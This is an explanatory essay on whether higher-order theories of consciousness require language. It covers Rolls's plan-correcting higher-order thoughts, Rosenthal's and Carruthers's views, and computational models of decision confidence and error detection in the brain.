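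Rolls describes the reasoning less formally. Someone whose plan has failed uses her knowledge of the situation and the probabilities to guess which step failed, for example that B did not do Y, and then looks for a way around that step. Otherwise she would have to change parts of the plan at random until something worked. If Ana had five options for each of her three steps, including the current one, she could make 125 different plans. Once she traces the failure to her cousin's step, she has only four alternatives to try.

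Engineers who train artificial neural networks face a similar difficulty, called the credit assignment problem. In a network with one layer of connections, an error in the output shows directly which connections to adjust. With more layers, training also requires calculating how much each earlier connection contributed to the error. Rolls (2020) notes in *Neural Computations Underlying Phenomenal Consciousness* that training can do this, but only with hundreds of trials and an explicit teaching signal. He adds that a trained network follows fixed rules and cannot evaluate and correct its own performance on a single new occasion.

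Ana has tried the plan once, and the missing food by itself is equally strong evidence against each of the three steps. If she replaced her cousin with a neighbour who would unlock the hall with probability 0.85, the plan's chance of success would rise to about 0.73. But if she could learn only from whether the food arrived, she would need to try each version of the plan nearly 80 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard.

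This is a good argument against learning from the final outcome alone, but a weaker one against reward learning in general. Some learning methods update their prediction of the reward at every step, so they can detect when the prospects got worse. In Ana's case, the predicted reward would drop when she found the hall locked. But such a method needs some basis for its predictions, and Ana's plan combines people and tasks in a way she has never tried. The main obstacle to reward learning is therefore that the plan is new, not that it has several steps, since a rat can learn a long route through a maze if it runs the route often enough.

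### Does the corrector need syntax?

Ana's calculation requires her to represent the steps separately, in order, with an estimate of how reliable each one is. She could do this without words, using a row of three pegs whose heights stood for the probabilities.

Rolls thinks that correcting a plan takes more than this, because the plan itself has syntax, which it needs to keep track of who does what. If a brain represented the brother, the cousin and the act of texting only by activating three groups of neurons, nothing would distinguish the brother texting the cousin from the cousin texting the brother. The same person may also appear in several steps, in different roles. Rolls concludes that whatever corrects the plan must process syntax too, because it must connect with the same symbols in the same arrangement.

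He is probably right that a plan like Ana's needs some such structure, but finding the faulty step may not. Ana could pick out "step two" by its position alone, much as Lurz's librarian uses a shelf mark. The argument for syntax is stronger for repairing the plan. To do that, Ana has to know that her cousin's job was to open the hall, that the caterer depended on this, and that a neighbour with a key could do it instead. She therefore needs to represent how the parts of the step fit together and what the next step requires.

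Even for repair, "syntax" can be read broadly. A flow chart with arrows between boxes of names and tasks would keep the roles apart and let Ana replace one name with another. Rolls could reasonably count this as syntax, since he means the correct and flexible binding of symbols in relations. In 2020 he allowed that the code might be mentalese "or simpler". On this reading, the claim that repair requires syntax is plausible but excludes little except systems that can't rearrange parts of their representations.

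It is also unclear whether Ana is thinking about her own thoughts. When she concludes that her cousin did not unlock the hall, she is thinking about her cousin. A mechanic who suspects the pump, the valve or the burner of a broken boiler can do the same calculation without thinking about her own mind. Rolls treats the plan as a first-order thought and the diagnosis as a thought about it, but in his example the diagnosis could equally well be a first-order thought about a series of events.

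Mental arithmetic, an example Rolls used in 2020, is a better case. Someone reverses a list of numbers in her head, or multiplies each number by 2 to the power of its position in the list, and then learns that she made a mistake somewhere. The mistake can only be her own, so she has to recall her mental steps and ask which one was wrong.

But Ana may represent these steps only as operations that could have gone wrong, not as beliefs. Rolls says that the correcting system would have the concept of a thought, so it could represent "I believe that food is available" as well as "food is available". This would be metarepresentation in the strong sense, which finding a slip in arithmetic does not obviously require. Ana would have more use for the concept if she asked whether she had been unlucky or had been wrong to trust her cousin as much as she did, because she would then be treating her earlier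 estimate as something that could be mistaken. But a simpler system could lower the estimate after the failure without representing it as anyone's belief.

### A code that nobody speaks

Rolls uses "language" to mean the syntactic manipulation of symbols. English is an example, but he thinks mentalese would be enough, and that it is less demanding than a natural language. Mathematicians sometimes have a hunch that a result is true before they can say why, and then work through a proof. He takes the step-by-step proof as a sign that conscious reasoning resembles language, but says it need not involve inner speech.

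Rolls's wording became more careful over time. In 2004 he wrote that the system that has higher-order thoughts "requires language". In the corresponding passage of a later chapter, *Consciousness, Decision-Making and Neural Computation* (Rolls, 2011), he wrote that it requires a brain system capable of higher-order syntactic thoughts. The later wording does not suggest that people must think in English, but it is close to a tautology.

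Rolls and Bermúdez therefore defend the vehicle claim for different codes. Bermúdez objects to mentalese because nobody is conscious of its sentences. This objection does not apply to Rolls's corrector, because Rolls accepts that higher-order thoughts need not be conscious. Rolls only needs the code to let the system find and repair the fault. On his theory, Ana's thought that her cousin would unlock the hall becomes conscious when she has a higher-order thought about it, but she would presumably be conscious of what the thought represents, not of the symbols that carry it.

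The choice of code also affects what evidence would count, since a person or an animal without a natural language might still have the kind of code Rolls has in mind. In 2004 Rolls left open whether animals have higher-order syntactic thoughts, and he considered this a question for experiments. The dance honeybees use to signal the location of food did not persuade him, because bees cannot combine its symbols freely. He was also unpersuaded by a female baboon who gradually moved to a spot where the dominant male could not see her grooming a younger male, because she might have learned from experience that he punishes her when he sees this. Better evidence would be an animal that made a new multi-step plan and, after a single failure, changed only the step that had caused it.

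### A proposed place in the brain

In 2020 Rolls suggested that the correcting system might use the left inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area and probably helps people put words in grammatical order. He reasoned that correcting a plan requires working memory, which lets people rearrange items as well as store them, and that working memory involves the prefrontal cortex. This gyrus is the most obvious candidate within the prefrontal cortex for handling syntax, and it connects strongly to parts of the temporal lobe involved in memory for meanings.

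These are reasons to look for the corrector there, but they are not evidence that the region corrects plans. The proposal also fits poorly with Rolls's broad definition of language. If correcting a plan takes a simpler syntax than that of English, a region's role in English grammar is only a weak reason to expect it to correct plans. Still, the proposal makes the theory easier to test, because if the region is essential, damage to it should make people worse at correcting new plans, even in tasks without words. Rolls says, however, that the region may be only one of several connected areas that contribute.

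It is also unclear how neurons could implement syntax. Rolls describes a model in which small patches of cortex, 2–3 mm across, each handle one grammatical role, such as subject, verb or object. He estimates that each patch could store about 10,000 items, roughly the number of words in a typical vocabulary. Activity passes from one patch to the next in a fixed order, which shows who did what to whom. So far the model handles only sentences with a subject, a verb and an object. Ana's plan also needs "if" and "then", so the model cannot yet represent the plan, let alone a thought about it.

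### Does correcting a plan feel like something?

Rolls also claims that feelings arise when this correcting system is at work. He thinks using language is not enough to produce them. The psychologist Larry Weiskrantz used to ask him every morning how he was, and when Rolls answered "Fine, Larry", Weiskrantz would tell him he had no right to say so, because he had not reflected on it. Rolls agrees that people can exchange such remarks without the relevant kind of processing. He does not think a signal of doubt is enough either, since in his network models a simple second network can register how confident a first network's decision was.

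He argues mainly from what people can conceive. He asks readers to imagine thinking about and correcting their own plans, and suggests that this could hardly feel like nothing. He extends the argument to colours, pleasures and pains because they can matter to a plan. For example, someone may have to reason about an antique's exact colour to decide whether it is genuine. He thinks only a very special system could use such information in planning without the person being conscious of it.

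Rolls gives even readers who share this intuition little reason to think that feeling *requires* the ability to correct plans. A toothache seems to hurt whether or not the person is planning anything. Rolls can answer that the pain is at least available for use in planning, but so is almost anything a person can notice, so this answer makes his claim harder to test.

Bermúdez objected to an earlier version of the theory in *Consciousness, higher-order thought, and stimulus reinforcement* (2000). He argued that it has implausible consequences for learning from reward and punishment if only one kind of action involves higher-order thought, and therefore consciousness. It would seem to follow, for example, that an animal without higher-order thoughts could learn to avoid a hot surface without ever feeling pain. Rolls accepts something close to this. In 2004 he wrote that reward learning and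 rule-following could produce much animal behaviour, and that this behaviour would not imply feelings even if it closely resembled human behaviour. Readers who are confident that a dog feels pain when burnt will count this against the theory.

Rolls hopes to make the link to consciousness more plausible by giving higher-order thoughts a useful function. This sets him apart from many who hold that a mental state is conscious because another state represents it. George Seli notes in *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012) that such theorists have generally questioned whether the higher-order state has any significant function. Seli argues that it has one in conscious thinking.

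But even if the thoughts are useful, it doesn't follow that the feeling is. Rolls said in 2020 that the computation solves the credit assignment problem at its own level, not at the level of subjective experience. (In 2004 he had still allowed causes to run between levels of description, such as a computer's software and its hardware.) A creature that did the same computation and felt nothing would therefore correct its plans just as well, and natural selection would not favor a creature with feelings over it. In 2011 Rolls ruled out such a creature by holding that such processing necessarily feels like something, though he admitted that some mystery remained about why. In 2020 he called the feeling an emergent property. Neither claim explains why the feeling emerges from this computation and not from another.

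Rolls says that the evidence for the claim about consciousness is circumstantial and may remain so. In 2004 he wrote that finding people who recalled past episodes and compared them with their present circumstances, but denied being conscious, would count against the claim. This is a weak test, because most rival theories would also predict that people who do this will say they are conscious.

Rolls made a more useful prediction in 2011. In experiments by Benjamin Libet and others, people seemed to become conscious of a decision only some time after it had occurred. Rolls expects this delay to shrink when people decide by reasoning, as in mental arithmetic, because the conscious system would then be making the decision and not just commenting on it. A shorter delay would support a link between consciousness and step-by-step reasoning, but it would not show that the reasoning must include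 thoughts about thoughts.

### Which programs would qualify?

Rolls is a functionalist, so he thinks a computer that performed the right computation would be conscious. A program that merely checks another program does not qualify, because the symbols must be grounded, meaning they refer to things in the world. The lower program must act on the world and receive information about the results, and the higher program must understand what the lower one is trying to do.

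Grounding clearly matters for correcting errors, since Ana needs some information about the hall to find out that it was locked. It is harder to say what gives a symbol its meaning. Rolls mainly proposes that evolution built organisms to want food and avoid pain, and that the reasoning system's goals must broadly agree with these basic goals, or the organism would act inconsistently. This may help explain why Ana's plans matter to her, but not why one of her symbols stands for her cousin and another for her brother.

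Rolls also excludes programs that use fixed rules to supervise a system that has no one-off thoughts about the world. The "fixed rules" criterion doesn't help much here, because a chess program follows fixed rules and can still find a plan for a position that has never occurred before, and neurons presumably follow fixed laws too. Given his account of what higher-order thoughts are for, a better test would be whether the system can find and repair the fault in a plan that is new to it.

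By that test, his 2020 remarks about trained networks need some revision. Language models can now write out a plan, read an error message and change the step that caused the error, without changing the connections they acquired in training. This counts against his claim that trained networks cannot correct themselves on a single occasion, but it fits his view that correction involves manipulating symbols. If such a system also met his conditions about grounding and understanding, he would have to say that it was probably conscious, although he warns against drawing practical conclusions from current theories. Someone sure that the system felt nothing could reject his claim about consciousness and keep the one about error correction.

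## Do higher-order theories of consciousness require words?

Rolls holds that the thoughts that make a mental state conscious must be able to inspect and repair a plan. The philosopher David Rosenthal, who has developed a rival higher-order theory since the 1980s, requires only that the thought represent its owner as being in the state. But if even such simple thoughts needed words, nobody without language could have a conscious belief, or perhaps even a conscious pain.

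### The thought that one is in a state

The theory starts from the fact that the same kind of mental state can occur with or without consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* uses David Armstrong's example of a driver lost in a daydream, who steers around obstacles that she must have seen but was not aware of seeing. People with blindsight, which results from damage to the primary visual cortex, say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but if an experimenter makes them guess what is there, they are usually right.

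In *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) explain the difference with the transitivity principle: a mental state is conscious when a person is aware, in an appropriate way, of herself as being in that state. Rosenthal's theory adds that this awareness is a separate thought, such as "I am seeing red".

The word "appropriate" excludes awareness that seems indirect. If a friend convinces Ana that she is jealous, she becomes aware of her jealousy, but it may still not be conscious. For the jealousy to be conscious, she must think that she is jealous without being aware of any inference or observation behind the thought. An unconscious inference could have produced the thought, because the theory requires only that her awareness *seem* direct.

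The higher-order thought is usually unconscious. It would be conscious only if Ana had a third-order thought about it. If every such thought had to be conscious, the series would never end. Rosenthal therefore doesn't expect people to find these thoughts by introspection. He infers that they exist because they would explain why some states are conscious and others are not.

On this theory, Ana's belief that Austen wrote *Middlemarch* is conscious if she thinks that she believes it. When she consciously thinks "I may be wrong", her thought about the belief is conscious too, so she must also have a third-order thought about that thought. Bermúdez's argument does not cover the unconscious higher-order thoughts that Rosenthal mostly needs, so the two views are consistent.

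Being aware of a belief is also different from assessing it, since the thought "I believe Austen wrote it" contains no estimate of whether she did. Brown, Lau and LeDoux, in *Understanding the Higher-Order Approach to Consciousness* (2019), point out that most higher-order theorists do not equate consciousness with metacognition or confidence. They suspect that consciousness and metacognition share brain mechanisms, because magnetic stimulation that disrupts the prefrontal cortex affects both. But Rosenthal's theory does not imply that a creature with conscious states can tell when it has made a mistake.

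### Reporting a state and expressing it

Rosenthal's main evidence for higher-order thoughts comes from what people can say about themselves. If Ana says "It's raining", she expresses her thought that it is raining, but she is talking about the weather. If she says "I think it's raining", she *reports* that thought. On Rosenthal's view, every sincere statement expresses a thought with the same content, so her report must express a further, higher-order thought that she thinks it is raining.

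In the same way, "Perhaps it was Eliot" only expresses Ana's uncertainty, while "I'm not sure" reports it and so is evidence of a higher-order thought.

If this is right, it explains why people can report their conscious states but not their unconscious ones. Someone with blindsight cannot sincerely say "I see a cross" because she lacks the thought that she sees one. If she had that thought, and it seemed direct to her, her seeing would be conscious. Brown and colleagues give the same explanation, but they describe a person who says "I see a red square" as reporting her higher-order thought. In Rosenthal's terms, she expresses that thought and reports her seeing.

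On Rosenthal's view, reports are evidence of consciousness, but a higher-order thought makes a state conscious whether or not the person ever voices it. In *Dennett, nonhuman animals, and consciousness* (2025), he contrasts this with Daniel Dennett's view that there are no facts about consciousness apart from its effects on later behaviour and memory, of which verbal reports are the main example. Rosenthal replies that most conscious states are too fleeting to have such effects.

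The argument shows that people have higher-order thoughts when they make reports, but it is less clear that they had them beforehand. If somebody asks Ana whether she can see the clock, the question might prompt the thought that she can. Her ability to answer would then show only that she could form the thought. This would suit the kind of theory Carruthers later defended, on which a state is conscious because a person *could* think about it.

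### What these thoughts owe to language

Rosenthal uses speech as evidence for higher-order thoughts, but he doesn't think they consist of words. In *Thought, consciousness, and the given*, Rosenthal (2025) holds that thinking comes before speech and often happens without it. Unlike Rolls, he is even reluctant to say that thoughts have syntax below the level of whole sentences. People can often express one thought equally well in sentences with different structures, and it would be arbitrary to pick one as the structure of the thought. This shows that a sentence's structure is poor evidence for the structure of the thought it expresses, but the thought might still have a structure.

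So Rosenthal rejects the vehicle claim, but he accepts something close to the acquisition claim for thoughts about *thoughts*. Ana cannot think that she believes something unless she has the concept of a belief or a thought, and he argues that people get this concept by explaining speech.

Rosenthal takes the explanation from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who imagined a community of people who talk and think but do not know that they have thoughts. They understand one another's statements from how people use them. A genius named Jones then wonders why people say what they do, and suggests that inner states cause their statements. He can describe these states only by the statements they cause. If a state makes people say that it's raining, he calls it a state "that it's raining". The others learn to apply his theory to themselves, at first by observing their own behaviour and later without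 doing so. Sellars thought that something like this happened gradually among early humans. Rosenthal adds that infants may acquire the concept of a thought through a primitive version of the same reasoning, with help from what adults say.

Sellars did not explain why people would stop needing to observe themselves. Rosenthal suggests the reason is that "It's raining" and "I think it's raining" are appropriate in roughly the same circumstances. With practice, switching from one to the other becomes second nature. Anyone who says "It's raining" could then just as easily have said "I think it's raining", and Rosenthal concludes that she must have the thought that she thinks it's raining. This, he argues, is why thoughts are always conscious when people put them into words. He extends the explanation to thoughts that a person is inclined to voice but doesn't.

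That a person could have said "I think it is raining" is a weak reason to conclude that she must have the thought it expresses. Weisberg and Rosenthal, criticising Carruthers, point out that being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it. By the same reasoning, being ready to say that one thinks it is raining is not the same as having the thought that one thinks so. "It is raining" and "I think it is raining" also differ in use in the very cases that matter for self-monitoring, since a person often adds "I think" because she is not sure enough to make the plain statement.

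Rosenthal's case for the acquisition claim also depends on rejecting the idea that people are born with the concept of a thought. He says this idea explains nothing without independent support. But if there were good evidence for an innate understanding of minds, children would not need speech to acquire the concept, and he would lose his reason for accepting the acquisition claim.

### Carruthers and the inner sentence

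In 1996 Carruthers gave language a larger role than Rosenthal does. His chapter *The involvement of language in conscious thinking* relies on what he called the reflexive thinking theory. According to this theory, a thought is conscious if its owner can think about it without having to interpret herself. He argued that humans meet this condition by imagining sentences.

Suppose someone silently says "The world is getting warmer". She uses some of the same mental resources as she would to hear the sentence, and short-term memory briefly keeps a record of it. With this record, she can think about the thought's wording as well as its content, and say to herself "That thought may have been too hasty". To do this, she also needs concepts such as belief and judgement, which Carruthers took to be largely innate.

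An imagined sentence is not always a thought. A person can imagine a French sentence that she doesn't understand, or somebody saying "Grass is purple" in a squeaky voice. The sentence counts as a judgement only if it has the right causes and effects, for instance by answering a question and leading her to remember its content. Carruthers admitted he did not know what gives a particular sentence this role, and he doubted that people can always tell by introspection whether it has it.

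Carruthers's main argument was against the view that real thinking happens in mentalese and inner speech only helps people remember it. On that view, a person would have to decode her inner sentences to find out what she thought, much as she decodes other people's speech. Her access to her thoughts would be indirect, so they would not be conscious. Carruthers also argued that people have no direct access to wordless thoughts, and that when they seem to, they are quickly interpreting themselves. He concluded that if people do any conscious thinking with definite propositions rather than pictures, inner speech must *be* that thinking.

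The conclusion is a version of the vehicle claim limited to human beings. Carruthers allowed for imaginary Martians who could think consciously in mentalese because they had direct access to it. The argument also relies on the common-sense belief that people do think consciously in propositions. Carruthers regarded this belief as the default and wrote that he needed only a draw to win. Someone who gives up this belief can accept everything else he says and conclude that inner speech is merely a conscious trace of nonconscious thinking.

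By 2000 Carruthers was defending a dispositional theory of conscious experience. As Weisberg and Rosenthal describe it, a first-order state is conscious if it is available to a "mind-reading" system, which attributes mental states, whether or not that system forms a thought about it. The 1996 theory had already defined conscious thoughts by their availability to further thought, but the later account of experience does not involve inner sentences. Carruthers eventually also gave up the claim that inner speech is conscious thinking, when he came to believe that people have to interpret their inner speech too.

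The dispositional version avoids duplicating detail. When someone looks at a busy street, her visual state already contains a great deal of detail, and it seems wasteful for a higher-order thought to repeat it all. Weisberg and Rosenthal reply that people are aware of less detail than they suppose. Someone may be aware of a dense grove at the edge of her vision but not of the colours and shapes of the individual trees. They also object that dispositions are too common. Most readers could become aware of the feeling in their left foot if somebody mentioned it, but this doesn't seem to make the feeling conscious beforehand, so Carruthers would have to say which dispositions make a state conscious.

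### Infants and animals

If someone's pain is conscious only when she thinks that she is in pain, having a conscious pain seems to require the concept of pain and some concept of oneself. Critics object that newborn babies and most animals probably lack these concepts but can still suffer.

Brown and colleagues list three replies that higher-order theorists have given: the concepts are innate, they are much simpler than critics suppose, or the higher-order state does not need concepts at all. The second reply is plausible for at least some of what a higher-order thought must represent. For example, a creature could represent many colour experiences with comparisons such as "darker than", without needing a separate concept for each shade. It is less clear how a comparison would help it represent the experience as an experience, rather than just the colour.

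Rosenthal tries to fill this gap for sensations. A young animal has to learn which sights go with which sounds, and which pains go with which visible causes. He argues that it must therefore have thoughts about which sensory inputs occur together, and that these thoughts are higher-order because they are about its own sensory states. But the animal could learn this by thinking only about objects. A kitten that connects the sight of a dog with the sound of barking might just represent that the dog is making the noise. To support his conclusion, Rosenthal would have to identify something the animal could not learn without representing its own seeing and hearing.

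Another reply replaces the higher-order thought with a higher-order *perception*. Armstrong and William Lycan think that an inner sense monitors mental states much as the eyes monitor the surroundings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a sense would represent experiences without concepts, so an infant could have it. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that the inner sense has no sensory qualities of its own, whereas vision has colours, and Brown and colleagues add that nobody has found it in the brain. However, the objection about qualities shows only that monitoring is unlike seeing or hearing, and monitoring could still be unlike thinking too.

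A theorist can also accept that creatures without language lack conscious states. Carruthers came close to this in *The involvement of language in conscious thinking*, where he proposed that humans owe their conscious mental life to the evolution of language. He added, however, that an innate understanding of minds may have been equally important. Rosenthal accepts the conclusion for thoughts but not for sensations, so he holds that an infant's or a crow's thoughts are probably never conscious, though its pains can be. He considers this close to common sense, since people ordinarily attribute conscious feelings to animals but have no firm opinion about animals' thoughts. The objection is therefore less troubling for him, because it is persuasive mainly when applied to pain.

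However, it also means that Rosenthal's theory offers little support to someone who thinks that animals are aware of their own doubts. If doubting is a kind of thought, a monkey that hesitates over a difficult choice may have a doubt, but on this view the doubt could not be conscious. If the monkey instead has a feeling of uncertainty, the feeling might be conscious in the same way as a pain. The theory alone does not settle whether the monkey has a doubt or a feeling.

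### When the higher-order thought is wrong

A thought about one's own mental states can be false. Weisberg and Rosenthal compare three people who each have the higher-order thought "I am seeing red". The first is seeing red, the second is seeing green, and the third is not seeing anything. On their theory, the experience seems the same to all three, because how it seems depends only on the higher-order thought.

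Critics find the third case especially hard to accept. If a person can seem to see red without any visual state, the visual state appears to contribute nothing to consciousness. The case also seems contradictory, because a conscious state is supposed to be one that a person is aware of being in, but here the state does not exist.

Some theorists reply that the brain would not produce a higher-order thought without a first-order state to trigger it. Weisberg and Rosenthal think this misses the point, since the theory should account for what such a case would be like even if it never happens. They argue that just as Macbeth is in a sense aware of a dagger that is not there, a person can be aware of a visual state she is not in. They conclude that a person can be in a conscious state that does not exist.

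This avoids the contradiction by using "being in a state" in an unusual way. Most people would say that Macbeth only seemed to see a dagger, and it is just as natural to say that the third person only seems to be in a visual state. Richard Brown instead proposes that the higher-order state, which does exist, is the one that feels like something. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that it would then feel like something to represent oneself as being in pain, but not to be in pain.

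They also cite evidence that such errors occur. In experiments on change blindness, people fail to notice an obvious change in a scene. Participants can report seeing an object as it was before the change while other measures show that their visual system has registered the new version. We would expect this if a higher-order thought had not changed along with the visual state. But the brain might have kept a first-order record of the old version alongside the new one, in which case the report would accurately describe an outdated state.

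Because such errors are possible, there is a limit to what a listener can learn from a sincere report. Suppose Ana says "I'm certain it was Austen". In Rosenthal's terms, she reports her certainty and expresses the higher-order thought that she is certain. If she is sincere, she has that thought, but her actual state may be closer to a guess. Her sincerity is therefore excellent evidence of how her mind seems to her, but it is evidence of her actual state only to the extent that her higher-order thoughts are reliable. Rosenthal thinks they usually are. Critics who reject the claim about conscious states that don't exist can still accept this limit, since they can agree that people sometimes misdescribe their own minds.

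A listener learns even less from an insincere report. Rosenthal thinks a liar only pretends to express a thought, as an actor does. A merely polite "I may be wrong" is therefore no evidence of a higher-order thought.

Ana herself may be unable to detect a sincere mistake. Someone who doubts her eyes can touch the object, but Weisberg and Rosenthal note that people have no comparable second way to check their inner awareness. People can still use the kind of evidence an observer would use. If Ana says she is certain but turns down a small bet on Austen at generous odds, both she and her listener have some reason to doubt that she is as certain as she thinks.

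## How can a system register uncertainty or error without words?

If Ana turns down a generous bet on Austen, something in her has registered a doubt, however certain she says she is. That doubt need not be a thought about her belief. Neuroscientists and psychologists have described several simple processes that could produce it without using sentences. Most of their models concern quick decisions about sights and smells, because experimenters can precisely control the evidence for such decisions.

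### Confidence from a single signal

Suppose Ana watches a cloud of dots that is equally likely to drift left or right. Her visual system summarizes the display as one number, x. On average, x is +μ when the dots drift right and −μ when they drift left, but random noise with standard deviation σ shifts x each time. Ana answers "right" if x is above zero and "left" if below.

To work out how likely she is to be correct, we can compare how often each direction would produce the value she got. If the noise follows the usual bell curve, the ratio of the two likelihoods is

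exp(−(x − μ)²/2σ²) ÷ exp(−(x + μ)²/2σ²) = exp(2μx/σ²).

Since the two directions were equally likely to begin with, this ratio also gives the odds that the dots moved right. Ana's answer follows the sign of x, so the chance that it is correct depends only on how far x is from zero:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ|x|/σ²)).

With μ and σ both equal to 1, Ana has about a 0.60 chance of being correct when x is 0.2, and about a 0.95 chance when x is 1.5. This is confidence as Fetsch et al. (2014) define it: the degree of belief, before any feedback, that a decision is correct. Her brain doesn't have to calculate the formula. It could use any signal that grows with the distance of x from zero, and make her hesitate or turn down a bet when that signal is weak, since that is when she is more likely to be wrong.

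However, the lowest value the formula can give is 0.5, when x is zero. Evidence favouring "left" would already have made Ana answer "left". A system that only rereads the signal behind its choice can therefore be unsure, but it can never rate its choice as probably wrong. People can, since they often know immediately that they have pressed the wrong key.

### A second signal

One remedy is to let more evidence arrive after the answer. Suppose x is 0.2, and Ana answers "right" with a confidence of 0.60. A moment later her visual system delivers a second, independent reading of −1. The two readings add up to −0.8, and the chance that the dots moved right drops to 0.17. Her confidence in her answer is now 0.17, and she would change the answer if she could.

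Fleming and Daw, in *Self-evaluation of decision-making*, treat these as a special case of a more general model in which one signal drives the choice and another drives confidence. Both signals depend on the dots and share some noise, for instance because the dots happened to clump together, but each also has its own noise. The two might travel along parallel pathways in the brain, or the confidence signal might be a later or degraded version of the choice signal.

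The system that computes confidence has no direct access to the choice signal, so it uses its own confidence signal and Ana's choice. For each direction, it multiplies the probability that the direction would produce that confidence signal by the probability that Ana would make her choice, given both the direction and the confidence signal. It then compares the two products to get the probability that she was correct.

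The table shows the results when Ana has answered "right". It uses settings from one of Fleming and Daw's simulations, in which both signals average +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and their noise has a correlation of 0.6.

| Confidence signal (positive favours right) | Chance that the dots moved right, from this signal alone | Chance after also considering that Ana chose "right" |
|---|---|---|
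| 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −0.5 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| −1 | 0.12 | 0.34 |
| −1.5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In the last two rows, the system rates Ana's choice as probably wrong, which the single-signal system cannot do. In the second row, the confidence signal is uninformative, but confidence is still 0.69 because Ana is usually correct on this task, so her choosing "right" is evidence about the dots.

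With these settings, Ana answers correctly 84% of the time. By calculation, the system would rate about 30% of her errors and about 3% of her correct answers as probable errors. Because she gives far more correct answers than wrong ones, roughly a third of the answers rated as probable errors would actually be correct.

The system would catch more errors if its confidence signal were less noisy, and fewer if that signal were more correlated with the one used for the decision. If the two signals were identical, it would catch none, because it would only be rereading the signal it had already used. To detect its own errors, a system therefore needs some information that did not go into the decision.

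### Evidence for the second signal

Fleming and Daw's model predicts that making a choice should change a person's confidence, because it gives the confidence system more information. In an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, people judged whether a word on a screen solved an anagram they had studied. Those who rated their confidence after deciding separated their correct answers from their wrong ones better than those who saw the word but rated their confidence before deciding. As Fleming and Daw acknowledge, their model also predicts that the two groups should differ in overall confidence, but the difference Siedlecka and colleagues found was not statistically significant. The group that decided first may also have had more time to think about the word.

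Brain stimulation gives more direct evidence. Fleming and his colleagues applied magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, while people made difficult visual judgements. Pulses that favoured the action people did not choose reduced their confidence when they were correct, and pulses that favoured the chosen action increased it. The pulses did not change accuracy. This suggests information about the action contributes to confidence, as the model requires, though Fleming and Daw say only that the result is potentially consistent with the model.

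Fleming and Daw also note that in earlier data, people's confidence ratings often seem to separate right from wrong answers better than the evidence behind their choices allows. This could not happen if confidence came from that same evidence. Other researchers have attributed the pattern to errors in estimating sensitivity. Fleming and Daw reply that it occurs routinely in their own experiments, and that a sufficiently precise second signal would explain it.

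The name "second-order model" can mislead, because a second-order inference in Fleming and Daw's sense need not be a second-order thought. The model doesn't imply that Ana's brain attributes a mental state to Ana, even though they describe the computation as equivalent to judging how well another person has done a task. It specifies what the brain computes, not how. Feedback on many trials could teach a simple network to produce the numbers in the last column without representing the choice signal. Even if the brain did estimate that signal, it would have a metarepresentation only in the weak sense, because the model doesn't require it to represent the signal *as* a belief.

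### Signals of error in the brain

When people make a mistake in a fast and simple task, electrodes on the scalp pick up a brief negative voltage at about the moment they respond. This signal, called the error-related negativity, seems to originate in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. It appears before anyone could tell the person they were wrong. Fleming and Daw think detection this fast may require evidence against the response to build up in parallel with the evidence for it, because there is hardly time for more evidence to arrive afterwards.

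Theories differ about what produces the signal. On one theory, the brain detects a conflict between two active responses, as when someone who meant to press the left key has begun to press the right one. On another, it has learned how likely errors are in a given situation. In Fleming and Daw's model, the brain uses the disagreement between two streams of evidence to calculate how likely the response is to be wrong. Boldt and Yeung found that the brain activity that distinguished errors from correct responses also predicted how confident people were in their correct responses. This supports Fleming and Daw's view that confidence and error detection lie on a single scale, from certainty of being wrong to certainty of being right.

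The early signal can occur without the person knowing about the mistake. In a 2001 experiment by Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, people had to look away from a target that appeared suddenly, and they often glanced at it without realising. The early signal, a negative voltage, was about as large for errors they missed as for errors they noticed. A slower, positive voltage, some 200 to 400 milliseconds after the error, was much larger for the errors they noticed. Later experiments disagree about whether the early signal also depends on awareness. Either way, the brain can respond to some errors that people cannot report, so the response cannot depend on their telling themselves they were wrong.

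### A network that monitors another network

In *Confidence-Related Decision Making* (2010), Andrea Insabato, Edmund Rolls and two colleagues modeled in more detail how neurons could monitor a decision. They built the model to explain recordings from rats that sorted mixtures of two smells and could abandon a trial before learning whether they had earned a reward. Insabato's *Neurodynamical theory of decision confidence* (2014) describes how the model works.

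The model has two networks of 1,000 simulated neurons each. In the first, one group of neurons stands for smell A and another for smell B. The neurons within each group excite one another, and each group suppresses the other through inhibitory neurons. When the network receives a mixture of the two smells, the groups compete until one fires fast and the other almost stops. The neurons fire at partly random times, so the group for the weaker smell sometimes wins, and the network makes an error.

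The winning group's firing rate already reflects how far to trust the decision. If A is the stronger smell and the A group wins, input from the smell raises the group's rate, and the stronger A is, the higher the rate. If the B group wins by chance, it receives less support from the smell, and its rate is lower the stronger A is. Insabato calls confidence an emergent property of the network because the modellers did not add a separate mechanism to produce it.

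The second network turns this graded signal into a decision to keep or abandon the first choice. It also has two competing groups, one for trust and one for distrust. The trust group receives the combined output of the two smell groups, while the distrust group receives a steady input as a reference. Trust usually wins when the first network's output is high, and distrust when it is low. The modellers set the reference so that trust won about 60% of the time when the mixture contained equal amounts of both smells. A higher reference would make the system more cautious without improving its first decisions.

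The model avoids the limit of the single-signal system because the smell continues to affect the first network after one group has won. If the wrong group wins, the continuing input does not support it, and its firing rate falls below the rate typical of a pure guess. A low enough rate is therefore evidence of an error, not just of a difficult mixture. Insabato kept the smell present throughout each simulated trial, although the rats smelled it for less time, and suggested that working memory might supply the input in a real brain.

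The second network needs no syntax, because it receives only a total firing rate from the first. It cannot represent which smell won or what went wrong, since the total is the same whether A wrongly beats B or B wrongly beats A by the same margin. The total is enough for deciding to try again, but not for working out what to do differently. Insabato and colleagues say they do not aim to explain the kind of monitoring in which a person reflects and comments on past events. They add that a third network could monitor the second in the same way. This would add another level of monitoring, but not the ability to represent the parts of a thought.

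Rolls holds that such a signal of doubt is not enough for consciousness, but Dehaene, Lau and Kouider count self-monitoring that leads to a subjective sense of certainty or error as one of two kinds of processing that people call "consciousness". This disagreement does not affect what the model shows about language, because the second network assesses the first without using sentences.

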